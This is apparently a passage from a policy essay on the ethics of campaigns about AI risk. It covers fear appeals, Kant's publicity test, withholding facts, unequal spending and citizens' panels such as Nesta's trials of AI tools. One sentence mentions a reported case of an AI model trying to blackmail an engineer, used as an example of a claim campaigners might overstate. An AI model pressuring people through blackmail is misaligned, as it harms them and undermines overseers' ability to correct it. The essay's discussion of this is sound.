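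The reply works when the campaigners believe the harm is real, describe its size honestly and ask for something that would reduce it. A group that fears extinction can fairly show a grieving mother and ask for outside testing of chatbots, because such tests might have protected her son. If it shows her and asks instead for a worldwide halt to training larger models, Ng is right to object. The halt would not change the chatbot her son used, and viewers would be supporting a cause nobody had explained to them.

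Ng is also right about exaggeration, and the Seismic paper contains some evidence for this. It recommends using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that news of Adam Raine's death makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, but they recommend stories like this for raising public concern, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that follows this advice without mentioning how rare the deaths are is manipulative, even if every story is true, because it exploits a known error in people's reasoning.

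Ng judges campaigners partly by whether they hold a consistent position or change it to whatever sways the public. That is a fair test, and outsiders can apply it to the AI industry's campaigns too. If a group stops talking about harm to children as soon as a survey shows that messages about electricity bills persuade more people, it was probably never very worried about children.

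## When organised persuasion is legitimate in a democracy

In complaining about message testing, Ng assumes that people can argue for a good cause by unfair means. Philosophers have long tried to work out which means are unfair. A rough answer is that organised persuasion is legitimate if people who oppose its aim could still accept its methods. The details are harder to work out, and they determine whether a government may advertise about a danger whose size experts dispute.

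### Is it manipulative to frighten people?

Nearly everyone thinks a campaign should not manipulate people, but nobody has found a definition of manipulation that fits every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of the proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Hardly any real campaign bypasses reason completely. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising as popular legend describes it, which makes people buy a drink without thinking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers a disguised government campaign. But most people would also call it manipulative when a teenager nags for a phone or a friend uses guilt to persuade,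 though neither hides anything.

It would go too far to condemn every influence that works on feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, does not count graphic warnings about smoking as obviously manipulative. A picture of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new and only make him take seriously something he already knew.

The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation deals better with fear. He proposed that manipulating people means trying to give them false beliefs, draw their attention to things that hardly matter to the decision, or stir emotions that do not suit the situation. Someone standing on a railway line ought to be afraid, so a friend who frightens him off it has not manipulated him. Fear becomes manipulative when a campaigner tries to make it greater than the danger warrants, or to attach it to the wrong thing.

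In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's campaign broadcast a film of a small girl counting flowers, followed by a nuclear explosion. It insinuated that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, notes that people often treat this "Daisy" advertisement as a model case of manipulation, although it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. His earlier account helps explain what was wrong with the advertisement. Nuclear war deserved all the fear the film could produce, but the campaign gave viewers no evidence that Goldwater made one more likely.

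Persuasion can be manipulative without deceiving anyone. For example, a group that published the names of neighbours who had refused to sign its petition would be putting manipulative pressure on the whole street.

Noggle's account is hardest to apply to extinction from AI, because nobody can say how much fear is appropriate without knowing how big the danger is. The same terrifying film will seem accurate to a researcher who puts the risk at 50% and manipulative to one who puts it at 0.1%.

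Two other ideas avoid this difficulty because they concern the persuader. The political theorist Keith Dowding would forbid persuaders to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A campaigner who fears extinction may therefore show her fear, but a company may not promote its policy by appealing to a mother's fear of China that it doesn't share. However, sincere fanatics easily pass this test. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators can simply be careless about whether their methods give people a real reason to agree. By that standard, even a sincere campaigner would be manipulative if she broadcast whichever film scored best without asking whether it gave viewers an accurate idea of the danger.

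### Could the sponsor announce its plan?

In 1795 Immanuel Kant suggested a simpler check, which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it depends on a principle that cannot survive being made public. Suppose a chipmaker plans to pay mothers to post its views as their own. The posts would stop working if the company announced the plan, so the plan fails the check. A ministry that plans to frighten people about cloned voices passes, because it can announce the plan in advance without making the campaign less effective. Kant meant the check only to identify wrong actions, so a plan that passes may still be wrong for other reasons.

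Some plans fail Kant's publicity test although there is nothing wrong with them. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, because the mafia would leave. They could announce a more general principle, that they keep the dates of raids secret, and this would pass. But a ministry could defend half-truths the same way, by announcing that it sometimes simplifies matters for the public's benefit. Kant never explained how general the principle should be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) treats this as an open problem. The test also favours the powerful, because a ruler whom nobody can resist can announce any plan without spoiling it.

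The legal philosopher David Luban offers a partial fix. On his view, if publicity would wreck a plan, that counts against the plan only when people would have good moral grounds for wrecking it. The mafia has no such grounds for dodging a police raid, so the need for secrecy doesn't count against the raid. But a mother's followers do have good grounds for ignoring her once they learn that she was reading a script.

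Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, took almost the opposite view to Kant, arguing that some acts, including some lies, may be right only if they stay secret, and that people should keep this doctrine fairly secret too. He worried that ordinary people would lie far too often if they heard that lying was sometimes right. Campaigners are no better than other people at judging when they deserve an exception to the rule against lying. Someone who believes that exaggerating AI risk could save humanity might find Sidgwick's argument attractive, but someone who sincerely believes that a slowdown would let China dominate the world could use it too.

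In John Rawls's theory of public reason, people who justify the use of political power should give their reasons openly and rely on ones that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse, whatever their religion or philosophy. A minister may therefore defend a limit on AI by saying that it protects lives, but not by saying that only God should create minds. Critics object that this asks religious citizens to leave out what they care about most. For AI, the bigger problem is that the theory rules out few of the arguments people make. Nearly everyone accepts both survival and prosperity as reasons, and they disagree about how much of one to give up for a small improvement in the other.

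### Withholding facts for the public's own good

Judges often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman used exclusions like this to defend epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what information people receive so that they will have truer beliefs. Jurors tend to give old convictions too much weight, so they may be more likely to reach the right verdict if they don't hear about them. Goldman concluded that someone who controls the evidence does not always have to share all of it, even when it is relevant and easy to share.

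A health ministry could use this argument. It might leave out the experts who put the risk of extinction near zero, because it expects the public to seize on their view and relax. If the ministry is right about the danger, people will end up closer to the truth.

But the ministry may be wrong. Goldman himself thought only an expert could justifiably control other people's evidence, and nobody has that kind of expertise about human extinction. Even a ministry that was right about extinction could do damage by withholding a fact, because the same fact bears on several questions. If it stopped mentioning that AI helps doctors find tumours, to keep attention on the danger, some patients might refuse a scan that would have saved them. To foresee this, officials would need to know what millions of people already believe.

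Judges also work under limits that a ministry would not have. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides know what the jury has not heard, and a higher court can correct the judge. After the trial, the jurors can look up whatever they like. A ministry would have to hide its facts from a whole country for as long as it wanted the effect to last, and no lawyer would speak for the other side. The British officials who played down the risk from beef in the 1990s meant well but misjudged what the public could bear to hear.

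Simplifying is still legitimate. A thirty-second advertisement leaves out nearly everything, but it is fair if the summary is representative and people can easily find the rest. When officials worry that the public will misread a fact, they can usually publish it and explain why they give it little weight.

### Why money matters when every message is true

Suppose one group spends £50 million telling people that AI finds tumours, and another spends £50,000 telling them that AI agents have broken into a company's computers. Both are telling the truth. Most people will hear about the tumours every day for months and never hear about the break-in, so a few donors' preferences will skew their picture of AI. Democracies give everyone one vote so that nobody's view counts for more than anyone else's, but donors who can buy most of the public's attention regain some of the extra influence that equal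 votes are meant to deny them.

Calvert (2024), in *AI Governance*, drew a similar lesson from a workshop of AI policy experts. He heard there that perceived threats attract government and private money, and that unrealistic ones lead to faulty policies. He thought it essential that no stakeholder hijack the discussion of AI's risks and benefits to serve its own interests.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. The practical objection is as strong as the legal one, because a government that could ration speech about AI could also ration its critics' speech. Giving every group an equal share of speech would not always be fair either. One group may be richer because it has a million members, and giving equal time to a well-supported claim and a silly one would mislead people.

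Adding speech is safer than removing it. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that American stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations broadcast roughly one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements, so the more the tobacco companies advertised, the more airtime their opponents got. Cigarette consumption per adult fell until 1970. In January 1971 a new law took cigarette advertisements off the air, most of the free messages went with them, and consumption rose slightly for a few years. Other things were affecting smoking at the time, so the messages may not fully explain these changes. But the rule put the case against smoking on the air without silencing anyone or requiring a decision about how much tobacco companies could spend.

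### What a half-truth costs later

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public from the coronavirus, and that health workers needed them. Many people wondered why masks would protect health workers but not them. Five weeks later the government recommended that everyone cover their faces. Officials said, with some justification, that the evidence had changed, but their earlier advice had mixed a claim about whether masks worked with a concern about shortages. That made it easy to suspect that other health advice had a hidden purpose.

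The damage from one episode like this is hard to measure. There is better evidence from Pakistan, though the deception there was complete. In 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that vaccination rates fell most in districts where Islamist parties had more support. The Taliban had used the news to attack vaccines, so people were reacting to propaganda as well as to the discovery, but the propaganda was based on something the CIA had actually done.

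Honesty can also make persuasion less effective. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. People who read a plain account of its drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

Even a campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone within two years has reason to protect the public's trust. She could be wrong about the date, and she would need the public to support any law or treaty she won for long enough to make it work. If she tells people that an AI model tried to blackmail an engineer and they later find out that researchers had made up the engineer, they may not listen when she warns them about a real break-in.

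### A health ministry advertises

Suppose a health ministry spends £20 million on television advertisements. In each, an intensive-care doctor says that many researchers think advanced AI could cause a disaster that kills huge numbers of people, that many others think this is exaggerated, and that the government is paying for tests. The ministry's name is on screen throughout. A website gives the range of estimates, with explanations from the people who hold them.

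The ministry's plan is legitimate. Some viewers will be frightened, but they will also have heard how uncertain the danger is and can adjust their fear accordingly. The ministry could announce the whole plan in advance. It has more money than any campaign group, but it is not using that money to promote one side.

Small changes to the campaign affect this verdict very differently.

| What changes | Is it still legitimate? | Why |
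|---|---|---|
| A safety charity or an AI company pays for the same advertisement and signs it | Yes | Viewers know who is speaking and can allow for the sponsor's interests |
| The ministry cuts the sentence about researchers who disagree | No | Viewers will wrongly conclude that experts agree, and their own taxes paid for the mistake |
| The charity cuts the same sentence and signs the advertisement as a campaign | Yes, within limits | Viewers expect a campaigner to argue one side, and opponents can answer |
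| The ministry warns about cloned voices instead, with no sceptics | Yes | Experts agree about this danger |
| The ministry pays fifty doctors to post the original, balanced text as their own opinion | No | The plan works only if the audience does not know about it |
| The ministry pays the doctors to post the warning about cloned voices in the same way | No | The advice is good, but the ministry is still hiding |

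Hiding the sponsor makes a campaign illegitimate even when every word is balanced and true. Leaving out doubts makes a ministry's campaign illegitimate when experts disagree, but not when they agree. Swapping one openly named sponsor for another matters least, though it affects how one-sided an advertisement may be and how far viewers should believe it. A charity may be one-sided, but it must not say that experts agree when they don't, and if it outspent everyone else a hundred times over, it would raise the problem of unequal money.

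Someone may object that these are niceties when everyone's life could be at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and most people would say he did the right thing. If manipulation can be right to save a city, the objector could argue, then it could surely be right to save the world.

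The comparison depends on assumptions that the experts dispute. The interrogator knows that there is a bomb and that finding it will save lives, but the ministry does not know how likely the disaster is or whether frightened voters would demand something that prevents it. The ministry would also be manipulating citizens, not terrorists. Those citizens are supposed to judge its policy, and they cannot do that if the ministry has tampered with their judgement.

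### Letting the public deliberate instead

So far the persuasion has gone in one direction. Many political theorists would rather have citizens work out the answer together, which is close to what Dewey wanted in 1927. Noggle notes that some of these theorists see this as the best remedy for manipulation, while others doubt it.

The usual method is a citizens' panel. The organisers invite households at random and choose from those who accept, so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, income and region. The members read a briefing and question experts who disagree. They then talk in small groups, where a trained facilitator keeps the loudest members from taking over, and vote or write recommendations. In a version called deliberative polling, they answer the same questions before and after, so the organisers can see what the discussion changed.

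Panels often hold these discussions in private so that members can give way to a better argument. James Madison later defended the same practice at the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. He thought that if members had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt bound to stick to their positions. A panel that meets in private can still publish its briefing, its experts' names and its votes.

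### A ranking, a comic strip and a note-taking tool

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence technology, asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. People chose between two statements at a time and could add their own. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports a score for each of the 136 statements, based on how often it won.

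The winner, with 67, was about making sure people fully understand AI systems and do not rely too much on what they don't understand. The loser, with 20, called for scrapping regulations and letting AI "run wild". The organisers concluded that people want regulation and care more about good oversight than about any particular danger.

The first conclusion needs some care, because a demand to regulate AI models like nuclear weapons scored 35, third from the bottom. Participants seem to have disliked both extremes. Statements that nobody could oppose also score well under this method. The wish that AI should help people and not hurt them scored 64, but it gives developers very little practical guidance.

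This was also more of a poll than a panel, since people ranked the statements without discussing them. Only six later joined a conversation with OpenAI. The organisers chose them from the first volunteers, after speaking to each to check that they were serious and available. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance on AI needed better tests but did not commit to any particular one.

The University of Sheffield let the public shape a campaign about AI. Its researchers, led by Susan Oman, held workshops in Plymouth, Sheffield and the Morecambe Bay and Lancaster area between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the university's *Let's Talk AI launches*. They asked residents which questions about AI they would like answered, and in what form. People wanted stories with characters they could recognise rather than webinars or reports, so an artist drew comic strips about AI in the media, in schools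 and in everyday life. Some of the characters were people the researchers had met. The strips went up on bus shelters in March and April 2026.

The bus shelters were the idea of Margaret Colling, a retired librarian from Morecambe who had joined an earlier people's panel on AI. She had learned there that AI helps to make decisions about people's benefits and makes scam emails harder to spot, and she realised that most people never hear this. The University of Sheffield used public research money for the campaign, and no AI company appears among its named backers. An article about the campaign in The MJ, a magazine for local government, criticises the habit of supplying information to a public assumed to lack it, because this suits the sender more than the receiver.

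Oman hopes the government will pay for a national version, but it would be wise to measure this one first. The researchers define success as raising awareness and changing conversations, according to Sheffield Digital, but the university's announcements include no measure of whether people who saw the posters understood AI better or spotted more scams. Asking people what they want to know also has a limit, because they can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. The three stories deal with things people already meet in their daily lives, not with extinction.

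Nesta, a British innovation charity, came closest to a proper panel. In 2025 it tested two AI tools for public services with what it called a Public AI Task Force, holding 36 workshops for 281 people. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 18 of the workshops, with 144 people, dealt with Consult, a government tool that analyses responses to public consultations. That leaves 18 workshops and 137 people for Magic Notes, which records, transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings.

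Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that only 13% of the Magic Notes participants were satisfied with the way social care worked at the time. After they had learned about the tool and discussed it, 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The first figure measures satisfaction with the existing service and the second measures support for the tool, so the difference between them doesn't show how far participants changed their minds. Someone could dislike the service and like the tool from the start, perhaps for that reason. In a separate survey, 86% of the public and of people who use social care thought the tool could improve services.

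The panel's work led Nesta to recommend rules for obtaining consent, a way for staff to report problems, and checks on whether the tool affected waiting times. Nesta researcher Aleks Berditchevskaia says the published report includes the developers' response to the findings and any changes they plan. OpenAI had not given the Collective Intelligence Project such a definite response.

### Who writes the briefing?

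If organisers can steer a panel, it only moves the problem of persuasion elsewhere. They can steer it by choosing which facts go into the briefing, or by setting the question in a way that decides the answer before the panel meets.

The American exercise is somewhat reassuring about this. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. However, the organisers also removed statements they could not act on, giving as an example one that said humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". That rule may be sensible for advising a company that builds AI, but it meant that nobody could vote for not building it.

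Nesta had a stake in the outcome as well. Kathy Peach, who directs the centre that ran the panels, told Horton that the government's plan for adopting AI was "bound to fail" without public support. In its announcement, Nesta described the process as helping to increase public trust in AI tools. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, was a partner in the exercise, and the tool already had 65,000 users in more than 200 organisations, according to Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care*.

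Nothing here shows that the briefing was unfair, and people may well like a tool that gives social workers more time. But if an organiser values panels because they raise trust, the public needs to know what happens when a panel lowers trust. Nesta's label will be more convincing once Nesta has publicly marked a tool as unready and a council has stopped using it.

In the Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *What's the secret to more meaningful conversations about AI?*, British science centres credit conversation with real people, rather than a "glossy campaign", with changing visitors' attitudes to AI. They count it as a success that audiences became more positive, but a conversation about a real danger ought to make some people more negative.

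Organisers can guard against their own bias by letting opponents write parts of the briefing and by publishing it before the panel meets. For a panel on extinction, researchers who see AI as a controllable tool could write one half, and those who expect it to resist control could write the other. The organisers could also randomly assign different briefings to different groups. If the groups still reach the same conclusion, the choice of briefing can't have mattered much.

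### How few people panels reach

Nesta's panels involved 281 people in a country of almost 70 million. Everyone else knew as little about the tools as before, however well the panel members came to understand them. Panel members also often come to see a question differently from people who have not spent days studying it, and those people may not see why they should accept the result.

In 2010 Oregon found a cheap way to share the work of citizen panels, by printing it in the pamphlet the state posts to every household about proposed laws on the ballot. Two panels of 24 voters each studied one proposal for five days, then wrote a page with their main findings and the best arguments on both sides. One proposal was for longer prison sentences for some crimes, and 21 of the 24 panellists opposed it. John Gastil and colleagues found in an experiment that voters who read the panel's page were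 much less likely to support the proposal. It still passed, and many voters had never heard of the panel.

A government could pay for a page like this about AI and advertise it widely enough that people read it. The government would then be running a campaign again and would have to put its name on it, but officials would not have chosen what the page said.
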